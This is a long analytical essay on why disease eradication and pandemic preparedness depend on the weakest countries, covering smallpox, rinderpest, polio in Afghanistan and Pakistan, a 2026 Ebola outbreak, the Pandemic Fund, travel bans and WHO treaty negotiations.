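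The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, but progress was slow at first. In 1966 its member states approved a budget for a more intensive campaign, by just two votes according to Barrett. The budget allowed only about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. Governments had some reason to be wary, since an expensive attempt to eradicate malaria was failing. But contributions stayed small even after the smallpox campaign had proved feasible. Barrett cites D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year during its first seven years.

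Over the whole campaign, international donors provided $98 million and the countries that still had smallpox provided $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. Cash from those first seven years made up at most $1.4 million of the donors' share. The rest came later or in other forms, such as vaccine, staff and WHO's ordinary budget. The countries with smallpox therefore paid about two thirds of the cost of a campaign that also saved rich countries a great deal of money. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days because it spends less on vaccination and health care.

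Barrett (2007) argues in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that theory would not have predicted this shortage. That article puts the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1, and Barrett's 2003 article puts it at about 90 to 1. The figures probably differ in whose spending they count and how heavily they discount future savings. By one estimate, smallpox cost the world about $1.35 billion a year in the late 1960s, including vaccination in countries that no longer had the disease. Ending that cost permanently is worth $27 billion at a discount rate of 5%, or $45 billion at 3%.

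| Discount rate | Benefit per dollar of all spending ($298 million) | Benefit per dollar of donors' spending ($98 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 | 276 |
| 3% | 151 | 459 |

The top left figure is close to Barrett's earlier ratio, and the bottom right figure fits the later one. A 3% rate would also explain why Barrett valued eradication at $5 billion for the United States, which saved about $150 million a year.

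The lower ratio is the better guide to whether the campaign was worthwhile for the world, because the higher one leaves out the $200 million that poorer countries spent to achieve the same results. Even if governments in 1966 had given the campaign only a one-in-ten chance of success, a ratio of 90 would have meant an expected return of nine dollars for each dollar spent. Doubts about success can explain some of the early caution, but not why money was still short when the campaign had nearly finished.

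### How the campaign reached the last countries

The campaign met several different obstacles, and each needed its own remedy.

| Obstacle | What the campaign used against it |
|---|---|
| Vaccine was weak or spoiled in the heat | Freeze-dried vaccine, much of it donated, with laboratory checks |
| Health services could not reach enough people | Searches for cases, with vaccination around each one |
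| Governments lacked experienced staff | Foreign specialists working with local teams |
| Smallpox returned from neighbouring countries | Work across whole regions, with searches after the last case |
| Nobody could rely on a government's report of zero cases | Inspection by independent commissions |
| Donors left the expense to others | No full solution |

The Soviet Union alone gave more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine. Donating vaccine worked well because a country with poor laboratories could not easily use money to produce reliable vaccine itself. The vaccine was also freeze-dried, so vaccinators could carry it for weeks in hot places without refrigeration.

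The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of every population. In crowded parts of India, the disease kept spreading even where reported coverage was high. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege and colleagues had too little vaccine for a mass campaign, so they looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped. WHO later made this method, known as surveillance and containment, central to the whole campaign.

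With this method, the weakest country needed enough trained people to find each outbreak quickly, rather than a health service that could reach nearly everybody. This was still a very large task in India, where more than 100,000 workers went from house to house in 1974 and 1975, but a temporary organisation could do it. India supplied most of the workers, and foreign epidemiologists provided some of the managerial skill that India's earlier attempt had lacked.

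Countries that had eliminated smallpox could still be reinfected. The disease returned to Botswana from South Africa and caused more than a thousand cases in 1972. Some of the last infections were in a religious group that refused vaccination and hid its sick. Bangladesh eliminated smallpox in 1970, but refugees returning from camps in India brought it back in early 1972. Both countries stopped it again, but had to pay for elimination a second time.

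In Ethiopia, where smallpox was mild and the government had more urgent problems, WHO paid for much of the programme and foreign volunteers did much of the early work. Teams used helicopters to reach remote areas during a civil war, and armed groups captured some of the teams. Outsiders in effect provided a good part of Ethiopia's contribution, which addressed both its lack of capacity and its lack of incentive. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in neighbouring Somalia in October 1977.

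Eradication brings its largest savings only when governments stop vaccinating, and they won't stop unless they believe that no cases remain anywhere. Some governments had concealed outbreaks, so WHO sent independent commissions to countries that had recently had smallpox, normally after at least two years of searching without finding a case. Searchers showed people pictures of the rash and offered rewards for reports. A final commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states accepted its finding in May 1980.

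The danger of an accidental release remained after certification. In 1978, before certification, a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially held the virus. Almost nobody is vaccinated now, so the world depends on those two laboratories keeping the virus contained and on there being no secret stocks.

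Henderson wrote that the smallpox campaign succeeded by "only the narrowest of margins". The people who ran it knew it best, though they may also have been inclined to remember it as closer to failure than it was. The two-vote majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because WHO could have proposed another budget the next year. The campaign was more likely to fail by running out of money while the virus survived in one or two countries. The other countries would then have had to choose between vaccinating indefinitely and risking its return. According to the official history, which Barrett quotes, support was barely adequate even in the last months before transmission stopped.

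Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed cattle and related animals, is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The first large campaign in Africa, from 1962 to 1976, came close to eliminating it there, but vaccination lapsed and surviving pockets reinfected much of the continent. Around 1990 scientists developed a vaccine that could survive for weeks without refrigeration, so trained herders could carry it into places such as southern Sudan, where war kept government vets away. The herders also had a strong incentive to take part, because the vaccine protected their own animals. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international bodies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

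### Polio and the Nigerian boycott

In 1988 WHO's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, Rotary International, Unicef and others, has since helped to cut cases of polio paralysis in children by 99%, according to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*. Two of the three types of wild virus appear to be gone, and only type 1 still circulates. Patel and Cochi (2017) report in *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame* that a global commission certified the eradication of type 2 in September 2015, and that nobody had detected type 3 since November 2012.

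The polio campaign's worst setback of the early 2000s began in 2003, when political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria claimed that the vaccine contained substances that would make girls infertile or infect children with HIV. Several state governments suspended vaccination. The claims were false, but people in Kano had some reason to distrust foreign medicine. In 1996 Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on children there during a meningitis epidemic, and some of the families later sued.

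Kano resumed vaccination in July 2004, after tests of the vaccine by scientists its leaders trusted and an agreement to use vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. More money would not have achieved this. The federal government in Abuja wanted vaccination to continue, so the weakest link was a group of state governments, and a treaty between countries would not have bound them directly.

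After 2003, polio spread from northern Nigeria back into 26 countries. It reached Indonesia in 2005 and paralysed about 300 children there. The boycott doesn't explain every reinfection, since some came years after vaccination had resumed and gaps in the receiving countries also played a part. Nigeria eventually eliminated wild polio, with much more support from traditional and religious leaders. Its last known case was in 2016, and an independent commission certified the African region free of the wild virus in 2020.

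### The last two countries

Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries where wild polio has never stopped circulating. WHO (2026) gives these yearly totals of wild polio cases for the whole world:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 |

Only nine of these 548 cases occurred outside the two countries, one in 2021 and eight in 2022. The rest of the world has therefore kept most of its protection, as the theory of critical coverage predicts, but it has had to keep vaccinating.

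In 2026 Afghanistan overtook Pakistan as the country with more polio cases. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 and had reported 11 in 2026 by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 21 cases in 2025. Its 2026 total was 35 in the 7 October edition of GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026), 42 just over two weeks later in Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and 50 by 6 November in Herriman's *Polio* (2026). The two countries have therefore had at least 61 cases in 2026, compared with 52 in all of 2025.

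These totals may still rise. In February 2026, WHO's director-general put the 2025 total at 41 cases (EMPHNET, *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*), but it later rose to 52.

Poliovirus crosses the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan in both directions. Afghan health authorities blame the increase in polio in their country on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Herriman reports that the viruses in all three cases found by then in Pakistan's Khyber district were genetically linked to Afghanistan. KabulNow (2026) describes another route, between southern Afghanistan and the Pakistani city of Quetta. The two countries are something like a single reservoir for polio, so it makes sense that both plan to hold their next vaccination campaigns from 12 to 18 December. Pakistan alone aims to reach more than 45 million children.

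A campaign of that size can still fail if it keeps missing the same children. Suppose each round reaches 80% of children and the vaccine always works. If each round misses different children at random, two rounds reach 96%. If every round misses the same children, ten rounds still reach only 80%, which is below polio's critical coverage of 83%. In *Lessons From the Polio Endgame*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) used a model of polio transmission to study groups that campaigns repeatedly miss. They conclude that relatively isolated groups gain little from high immunity around them, and that failing to reach them is the root cause of the delay in eradicating polio.

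The obstacles to reaching them are partly political. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have largely replaced house-to-house vaccination with fixed sites such as mosques, which miss children whose parents don't bring them. KabulNow reports that WHO has urged the Taliban to make the most of these sites and to explore house-to-house vaccination where feasible. In Pakistan, militants have killed many vaccinators and the police guarding them. The United States also damaged trust there in 2011, when the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden.

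Afghanistan doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups of countries: those that cannot act, those that will not, and those that do not benefit enough to act. It needs outside money and vaccine, but donors can't buy access to homes from a government that regards house-to-house visits as a security risk. It would also be unfair to call Pakistan unwilling, since it runs several national campaigns a year. However, it does not fully control some of the districts that matter most.

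The polio campaign has misread low case numbers before. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the programme's Independent Monitoring Board thought Pakistan's apparent progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against COVID-19. If so, R fell because people met less often, not because vaccinators reached the children they had been missing, and it rose again when ordinary life resumed. Dawn also reports that the board warned in *The Glass Mountain* (2025) that, after 37 years and $22 billion, traditional methods were bringing diminishing returns. In its next report, in 2026, the board reported encouraging progress in Pakistan and growing concern about Afghanistan, according to GPEI.

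### Money and missed deadlines

GPEI's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record an approved budget of $786 million for 2026 and refer to an overall budget reduction. The entire smallpox campaign cost something like $2 billion in today's money, and the polio campaign has already cost roughly ten times as much. A lack of money therefore cannot be the main reason polio has lasted so long.

A lack of funding could now become a more serious obstacle. In its response to the monitoring board, GPEI said the loss of long-standing donor support would create new challenges. Its 2026 plan directs money to the highest-risk parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. This is sensible for a weakest-link task, but other countries still need enough money to keep immunity high.

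The target date for eradicating polio was originally 2000 and has moved repeatedly. *Polio eradication* describes a later plan to finish by the end of 2018, which GPEI then extended to at least 2021. In 2024 GPEI extended its strategy again, aiming to certify the end of wild polio by the end of 2027 and the end of type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by the end of 2029. The 2027 target now looks out of reach, because certification requires a long period without any detected virus and Pakistan had a case as recently as 16 October 2026.

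### Ending vaccination is a second weakest-link game

Even if Afghanistan and Pakistan eliminate the wild virus, countries will have to stop using the oral vaccine, because its weakened live virus can give rise to vaccine-derived polio. *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication* explains that the campaign has relied on this vaccine despite this risk because it produces immunity in the gut, which is essential for blocking transmission.

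Barrett has pointed out that ending polio vaccination is itself a weakest-link game. Once the wild virus is gone, a country that keeps giving the oral vaccine continues to release live virus. Countries that have stopped have more children without gut immunity every year, so they are increasingly exposed to outbreaks that begin in a country that has not. The danger can't end until the last country stops.

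Countries may all keep using the oral polio vaccine because each doubts that the others will stop. A government that expects its neighbours to stop would like to stop too, but if it expects one of them to continue, it may prefer to continue as well or to pay for the injected vaccine. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and protects children from paralysis without starting outbreaks, but it costs more and does less to prevent infection of the gut.

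*Health and economic consequences of different options*, a modelling study of when to stop using each type of oral polio vaccine, warns that cutting back vaccination campaigns too much before stopping would lead to vaccine-derived outbreaks afterwards. A country can therefore be the weak link by stopping too late, or by vaccinating too little before everyone stops.

The withdrawal of type 2 from the oral vaccine in 2016 was a trial of this second game. The coordination worked well, with about 155 countries and territories making the change within a few weeks. But vaccine-derived outbreaks of type 2 continued and then grew. Some of the viruses were already circulating when countries made the change, and immunity to type 2 fell among children born later. Health workers also had to fight the outbreaks with more type 2 oral vaccine, which started new ones. Since 2021 they have had a modified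 vaccine that is much less likely to start outbreaks.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 64 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio by 7 October 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025, according to GPEI. That is more than the year's known total of wild cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan combined. South Sudan had 20 vaccine-derived cases of type 1 and seven of type 2 by 25 November, according to a later edition of GPEI's *Polio this week* (2026). The weakest links for wild and vaccine-derived polio are therefore mostly in different places. Success in southern Afghanistan would end the wild virus but would not close the gaps in central Africa.

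### Why polio has been harder than smallpox

Polio would probably have been harder than smallpox for any institution to eradicate, mainly because most polio infections are invisible, so the smallpox campaign's success does not by itself show that it had better institutions. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed a recognisable rash, and people rarely infected others before they felt ill. Wild type 1 polio paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects, and for type 2 the proportion is nearer one in 2,000. In a type 1 outbreak, there is a 50% chance that none of the first 138 infections causes paralysis, so vaccinating around the first known case usually comes too late to contain the outbreak.

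GPEI therefore also tests sewage. In the week to 25 November 2026, Pakistan reported no new cases of wild polio, but samples collected in October from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province and Islamabad contained the virus. Sewage testing can show that polio is present in a city, but not which households to visit.

The vaccines differ almost as much. One successful smallpox vaccination protected a person for years and left a scar, so vaccinators could see whom they had missed. Even vaccination a few days after exposure often prevented the disease. Children need several doses of oral polio vaccine, and each dose works less well where sanitation is poor and other gut infections are common. If a dose immunises 65% of the children who are not yet immune, two doses bring immunity above 83%. If it immunises only 20% of them, reaching the same level takes eight. Vaccinators therefore have to make the most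 visits in the places where polio spreads most easily.

Repeated visits test people's trust. Parents in a poor district may see vaccinators come for polio many times while nobody comes to provide clean water or treat other illnesses. People resisted smallpox vaccination too, and in the last years of the campaign in South Asia some teams vaccinated people by force. The smallpox campaign had to win or override people's consent less often than the polio campaign, but some of the methods it used would be wrong today and would probably worsen distrust of the polio vaccine.

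Smallpox eradication succeeded in Ethiopia and Somalia despite fighting, so war alone doesn't explain why smallpox was eradicated and polio hasn't been. A smallpox team needed access to the area around an outbreak for a few weeks, while polio vaccinators need to return to the same homes for years, which gives armed groups many more chances to refuse them. Some of the polio campaign's failures still can't be blamed on the disease, because Nigeria and India eliminated the wild virus with the same vaccine and the same problem of symptomless infections.

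### Would control be a better aim?

Some experts think that countries should have settled for keeping polio rare. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* recounts that in 2006 *Science* published a series of papers questioning whether eradication was feasible. One of the critics was Isao Arita, who had led the smallpox campaign in its final years. The critics proposed that once there were 500 cases a year or fewer, countries should make polio vaccination part of their general immunisation work. They also argued that poor countries had to work so hard to use GPEI's resources that other public health efforts suffered.

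*Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* describes an analysis, prompted by this debate, which found that eradication would be better than control for both health and costs in the countries that used the oral vaccine, assuming eradication was feasible "in a reasonable time". The modellers also rejected the widespread pessimism about India, arguing that intensive enough vaccination could eliminate the virus there. India did eliminate wild polio, and had its last case in January 2011.

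How long a reasonable time is depends on what eradication would save. Suppose that trying to eradicate polio costs $500 million a year more than controlling it, until the attempt succeeds. At a discount rate of 5%, these are the longest attempts that would still be worthwhile:

| Yearly saving after eradication, compared with control | Longest worthwhile attempt |
|---|---|
| $250 million | 8 years |
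| $500 million | 14 years |
| $1.5 billion | 28 years |

With equal extra costs and savings, an attempt that began in 2006 would have needed to finish by about 2020 to be worthwhile. Countries may still be right to continue, because they can't recover the money already spent and the same calculation now starts from today. But eradication can look worthwhile every year if planners assume success is near, and still be a bad investment overall. Given the missed deadlines, planners should assume a longer wait than the official one.

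The savings will also be smaller than for smallpox, because many countries expect to keep using the injected polio vaccine for years after eradication, whereas they could stop smallpox vaccination altogether. But control is less secure than the critics' proposal might suggest. Polio has stayed below their threshold of 500 wild cases in every year since 2018, but only with continuing campaigns. Barrett's reasoning about donors' incentives suggests they might lose interest if eradication were no longer the aim, and cases could then rise well above the threshold again.

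Vaccinators can partly address the critics' concern about other health work, without giving up eradication, by bringing other services that families want. Pakistan's December campaign, for example, will give children vitamin A with the polio drops. Such services would be useful even if polio were never eradicated, and they might persuade some of the parents who now refuse vaccination. They can't help children whom vaccinators aren't allowed to visit, so the case for continuing the eradication campaign depends heavily on whether the Taliban authorities will permit house-to-house vaccination in southern Afghanistan.

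## Have standing rules and funds raised the weakest defences?

Countries must keep up their defences against most infectious threats indefinitely, unlike an eradication campaign, because the next outbreak may come from an animal, a laboratory or a new virus. The main rules for these defences are the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005, two years after China's concealment of SARS had shown how little the old rules could do. The new version came into force in 2007 for nearly every country. It binds every WHO member that doesn't object within a fixed period, so it didn't have to wait for every parliament to ratify it.

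### Two duties and no penalties

The first duty is to report. When officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they assess whether it has a serious effect on health, is unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The last criterion makes reporting more likely to be compulsory when a government has the most to lose by it. WHO may also follow up unofficial reports, such as news stories, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours.

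The second duty is to build "core capacities", including laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Countries had until June 2012 to do this, with possible extensions to 2014 and then 2016. By late 2014, 64 countries had told WHO that, by their own assessment, they had the required capacities, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied. The 48 matter more than the 64 for a weakest-link task, because everyone's protection depends on the least prepared countries.

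Countries that missed the deadline faced no fine, loss of rights or compulsory inspection. The Regulations call for countries to help one another but set no amount, so poor countries had a legal duty without the money to carry it out. Penalising them would have been hard to justify, but governments that could have built the capacities and chose not to also faced no penalty.

### Do capacity scores predict anything?

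After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, WHO and its partners introduced the Joint External Evaluation. A country volunteers, scores itself, and then agrees on final scores with a visiting team of foreign experts. Each of about 19 areas is scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). A private ranking, the Global Health Security Index, uses public information, so it also covers countries that have not volunteered. Its 2021 edition gave Somalia 16 points out of 100, with Yemen and North Korea barely higher. The average was about 39, and the United States came first with 76.

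The United States and the United Kingdom had also held the top two places in 2019, shortly before both suffered badly from COVID-19. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, found no clear link between either kind of score and infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another more did tend to have fewer infections. If this association is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections by about 13%, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have reduced them by about 40%.

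One objection is that countries with poor laboratories and death registers missed more of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes low scorers look better than they were. Low scorers also tend to have young populations, who were less likely to die of the disease. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that higher scores on the index were associated with lower mortality. But the *Lancet* study had also tried to correct for undercounting and age, so the disagreement remains.

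COVID-19 is an imperfect test of these scores because it shows how countries coped with a virus that had already spread around the world. The weakest-link argument is about whether a poorly prepared country lets an outbreak spread that widely.

### Paying for preparedness

Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. The fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, including $700 million from the United States, according to *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), a report by the Independent Panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19. By early 2026 the fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants. Countries had asked for more than six times the money available.

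The Pandemic Fund's first three rounds of grants did not go mainly to the weakest countries. In the third round, for example, Mexico and Türkiye each received $25 million, about the same as Somalia, while South Sudan received $21.6 million (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Somalia's grant was much larger per person, but a fund that aimed only to raise the weakest defences would probably have given Mexico nothing.

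In April 2026 the Pandemic Fund reserved up to $244 million for fifteen countries with especially high risks and large gaps that had not yet received a grant of their own. They include Afghanistan, Haiti, Sudan and the Central African Republic. A likely reason they had gone without is that weak health ministries lack the staff to write a winning application. The Fund's *Guidance Note For Applicants of the Fourth Call to Proposals* (2026) sets each country's maximum grant in advance and gives the country a year to apply. In exceptional cases an international agency can apply on its behalf.

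The average is about $16 million per country, or $5.4 million a year over a three-year grant. That could equip some laboratories, but somebody must keep paying the staff after the grant ends. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding, roughly twenty times what the Fund has awarded in an average year.

For each dollar it grants, the Fund aims to attract five from international partners and four from the recipients' own budgets. So far it has secured promises of about $4.40 from partners and $2.90 from recipients. By mid-2025, partners had paid out 45% of what they promised in the first two rounds, and recipients only 21.5%. Both can also contribute in kind, such as with staff time or buildings, which are hard to value. The Fund's advertised portfolio of $11.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to what countries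 have received.

The matching target also fits poorly with the Fund's purpose, because a government that can add four dollars to every dollar it receives is unlikely to be the weakest. The Fund therefore doesn't expect countries in debt distress, or at high risk of it, to meet the target.

Another difficulty is the Samaritan's dilemma. The grant ceilings depend partly on how large a country's gaps are, so a government that neglects its laboratories could qualify for more money. Few governments would do this deliberately for grants this small. The grants also pass through bodies such as Unicef and the World Bank, which makes it harder for a government to take the money and do nothing.

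The Pandemic Fund has reported some early results. According to its *Strengthening our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (2026), use of the "7-1-7" targets rose sixfold in a year across 26 countries. The targets are to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete the first response within another seven. The increase in use does not show whether countries met the targets.

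### Ebola in two neighbouring countries

In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of the rare Bundibugyo type of Ebola, for which there is no vaccine. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in DRC for two months* (2026) cites WHO's estimate that the outbreak had begun about two months earlier. A laboratory confirmed it four weeks after the first known patient fell ill, whereas the 7-1-7 targets allow a week for detection.

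By 17 November the DRC had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). Neighbouring Uganda had 20 cases and two deaths. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended Uganda for controlling transmission so quickly, with no new case after 16 July.

Uganda is one of the Pandemic Fund's fifteen countries, so by that measure it was among the places most likely to fail. But it has fought Ebola repeatedly since 2000, and scientists first found this type of the virus in its Bundibugyo district in 2007. Uganda could also prepare once the DRC had raised the alarm, whereas in the DRC the virus had already spread through a densely populated region with armed groups. Still, Uganda's success shows that a country beside the weakest link can protect itself, though it has to keep doing so for as long as the epidemic next door continues.

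In June the Pandemic Fund made up to $220.6 million available for the Ebola response, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). In September governments and organisations mobilised $2.9 billion in cash and in kind, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC hails 2.9-bln-USD pledge* (2026), twice the total of the Fund's preparedness grants to all countries. Spending another $1.4 billion on preparedness would pay for itself in emergency spending alone if it had about a one-in-two chance of preventing one such epidemic, though nobody knows whether it would. Donors found the $2.9 billion within months of the outbreak, after struggling for years to find half as much for preparedness.

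### Why punishing a report can lower the minimum

The United States was the first country to ban travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan. Within two weeks of the DRC's announcement, 15 countries had imposed restrictions, according to Cullinan's *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (2026). In June, WHO's director-general argued that restrictions on Uganda were unnecessary because it was reporting openly, and that they harmed its economy while doing little to stop the disease (allAfrica, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026). Many countries similarly stopped flights from southern Africa in November 2021, within days of South African scientists announcing the Omicron variant of COVID-19.

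The Regulations require a country that goes beyond WHO's advice to give scientific reasons, but set no penalty if it doesn't. The country that reported the outbreak bears the resulting losses.

Suppose that an outbreak will cost a country 100 if it conceals the outbreak, and 60 if it reports early and gets help. Reporting also brings restrictions that cost it R. If it conceals the outbreak, others find out anyway with probability d and impose the same restrictions. The country is better off reporting if 60 + R is less than 100 + dR, that is, if R is below 40/(1 − d).

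| Chance that others find out anyway | Restrictions the country will bear and still report |
|---|---|
| 0% | Up to 40 |
| 50% | Up to 80 |
| 90% | Up to 400 |

So a country facing restrictions that cost 100 would keep quiet if it had an even chance of avoiding discovery, but not if the chance were one in ten. WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports helps by making discovery more likely. Giving more help to countries that report outbreaks also works. If that help reduced the cost of a reported outbreak from 60 to 40, the middle figure in the table would rise from 80 to 120.

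The model leaves out a worse possibility, that the government chooses not to look for outbreaks. A country without a good laboratory has nothing to report and cannot be caught lying. If other countries punish those that find outbreaks, a poor government has less reason to build a laboratory, and the minimum level of defence falls.

South Sudan had no recorded Ebola case when other countries banned its travellers, so the ban could not have been a penalty for reporting one. It may even have removed a reason to conceal cases, because the country's travellers were already banned. But it also meant that South Sudan would have gained nothing by proving it was free of Ebola.

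Some travel restrictions can still be justified. In October one traveller tested positive in Kenya and another in Nigeria after passing through Uganda. Both had been, or probably had been, in the DRC. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that Uganda then stopped such travellers from passing through, months after facing restrictions itself. Uganda also warned that it would prosecute people who crossed by unauthorised routes, though a ban may push travellers onto those routes, where they avoid screening. A restriction based on recent exposure, with a review date, deters reporting less than a ban on a whole nationality.

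### A treaty about what comes back

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They also create a mechanism for coordinating funding and a committee that oversees progress and can advise governments but not punish them.

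The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, goes further on some subjects. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly* describes the agreement's provisions on spreading production of medical products more widely as the first such commitments in any international agreement. But the agreement is not yet in force, because countries postponed its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The agreement's target is for participating manufacturers to provide 20% of their production for WHO to distribute in a pandemic, at least half of it free.

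The annex addresses a long-standing grievance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably couldn't afford. The country was supplying information that protected everyone, with no assurance of getting protection in return.

The same disagreement persists in the pandemic annex talks. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars". The African group proposes that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. Pakistan responded to the objection that companies could obtain the genetic sequences elsewhere by saying that countries will share quickly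 "when they can see what comes back". That is plausible, but a contract that takes weeks to sign would slow the first vaccine, a best-shot good that everyone needs.

Countries have yet to settle some of the basic terms of the PABS annex. In September, they discussed which pathogens it should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should supervise them (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). They had meant to approve the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). After nine rounds without a deal, negotiators reported considerable progress in November and planned three more rounds for early 2027 (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic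 Agreement PABS Annex*).

According to MyJoyOnline, countries can sign only after that, and the agreement takes effect once 60 have ratified it. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would start in early 2029. It would then bind only the countries that had ratified it, and the first 60 need not include those with the weakest defences.

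### What the United States took with it

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had already rejected the 2024 amendments and taken no part in the final negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* quotes the expert Kavanagh, who saw a possible benefit in the country's absence from the talks because the administration seemed intent on dismantling global public health work.

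The US departure from WHO reduces the help that weaker countries get. The US itself has some of the best laboratories and epidemiologists in the world, so leaving does not make it the weakest link in detecting outbreaks. But it had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth. Money for WHO is a summation good, so other donors can in principle make up the difference, though they have not fully done so.

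The US withdrawal from WHO, which came with cuts in US aid, may well have made a late discovery of Ebola more likely, but one outbreak can't show by how much. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* suggests that gaps in capacity and too little money for surveillance probably hampered the US government, WHO and Africa's health agency. WHO and its partners had also missed the early spread of Ebola in Guinea in 2013 and 2014, when the United States was still a member.

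### What happens when inspectors can close a market

Aviation safety rules are backed by both inspections and a penalty. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has carried out compulsory audits of how well governments supervise their airlines' safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has made its own assessments since 1992, using the UN agency's standards. If a country's aviation authority fails, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. The country's airlines can then keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

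| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 1 year 2 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | 2 years 11 months |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | 6 years 3 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | 9 years 4 months |

In India, the threat of a downgrade seems to have worked before the downgrade itself. The cabinet approved 75 more full-time safety inspectors eleven days before the FAA announced it, which is good evidence that the assessment changed what the government did. The table is weaker evidence because it lists only countries that recovered, and some of them might have improved without the penalty.

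Exclusion has done much less for the DRC. The European Union put the country's airlines on its first blacklist in 2006, and they were still on it nearly twenty years later. The ban protects European passengers, but it has not given the DRC a competent aviation authority. Unlike India, a poor country at war may have no inspectors to hire and no valuable market to lose.

The penalty also protects the countries that impose it more reliably than a travel ban does. An unsafe aircraft that cannot land in New York is no danger there, whereas the Ebola virus reached Nigeria from the DRC through Uganda. The laboratory experiments with a choice of partners left out this risk that a threat can still reach those who exclude its source.

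But health officials could copy how the FAA rates other countries' aviation oversight. It judges whether a government has enough inspectors and adequate laws, not how many faults its airlines report, so a country doesn't lose its rating for reporting a near miss. Travel bans, by contrast, penalise countries that find cases, however good their defences are.

### Matching the device to the problem

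The devices fail for different reasons, and much depends on why a country's defences are low.

| Why the defences are low | What can help | Main limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| The government doubts that others will do their part | Common standards and published evaluations | Evaluations are voluntary, and their scores may not predict performance |
| It lacks money, staff or control of its territory | Grants, supplies and foreign specialists | Grants are small and last three years; none of these ends a war |
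| It could act but gains too little, or is holding out | Payment for results, or exclusion from something it values | Health rules offer neither on a large scale |
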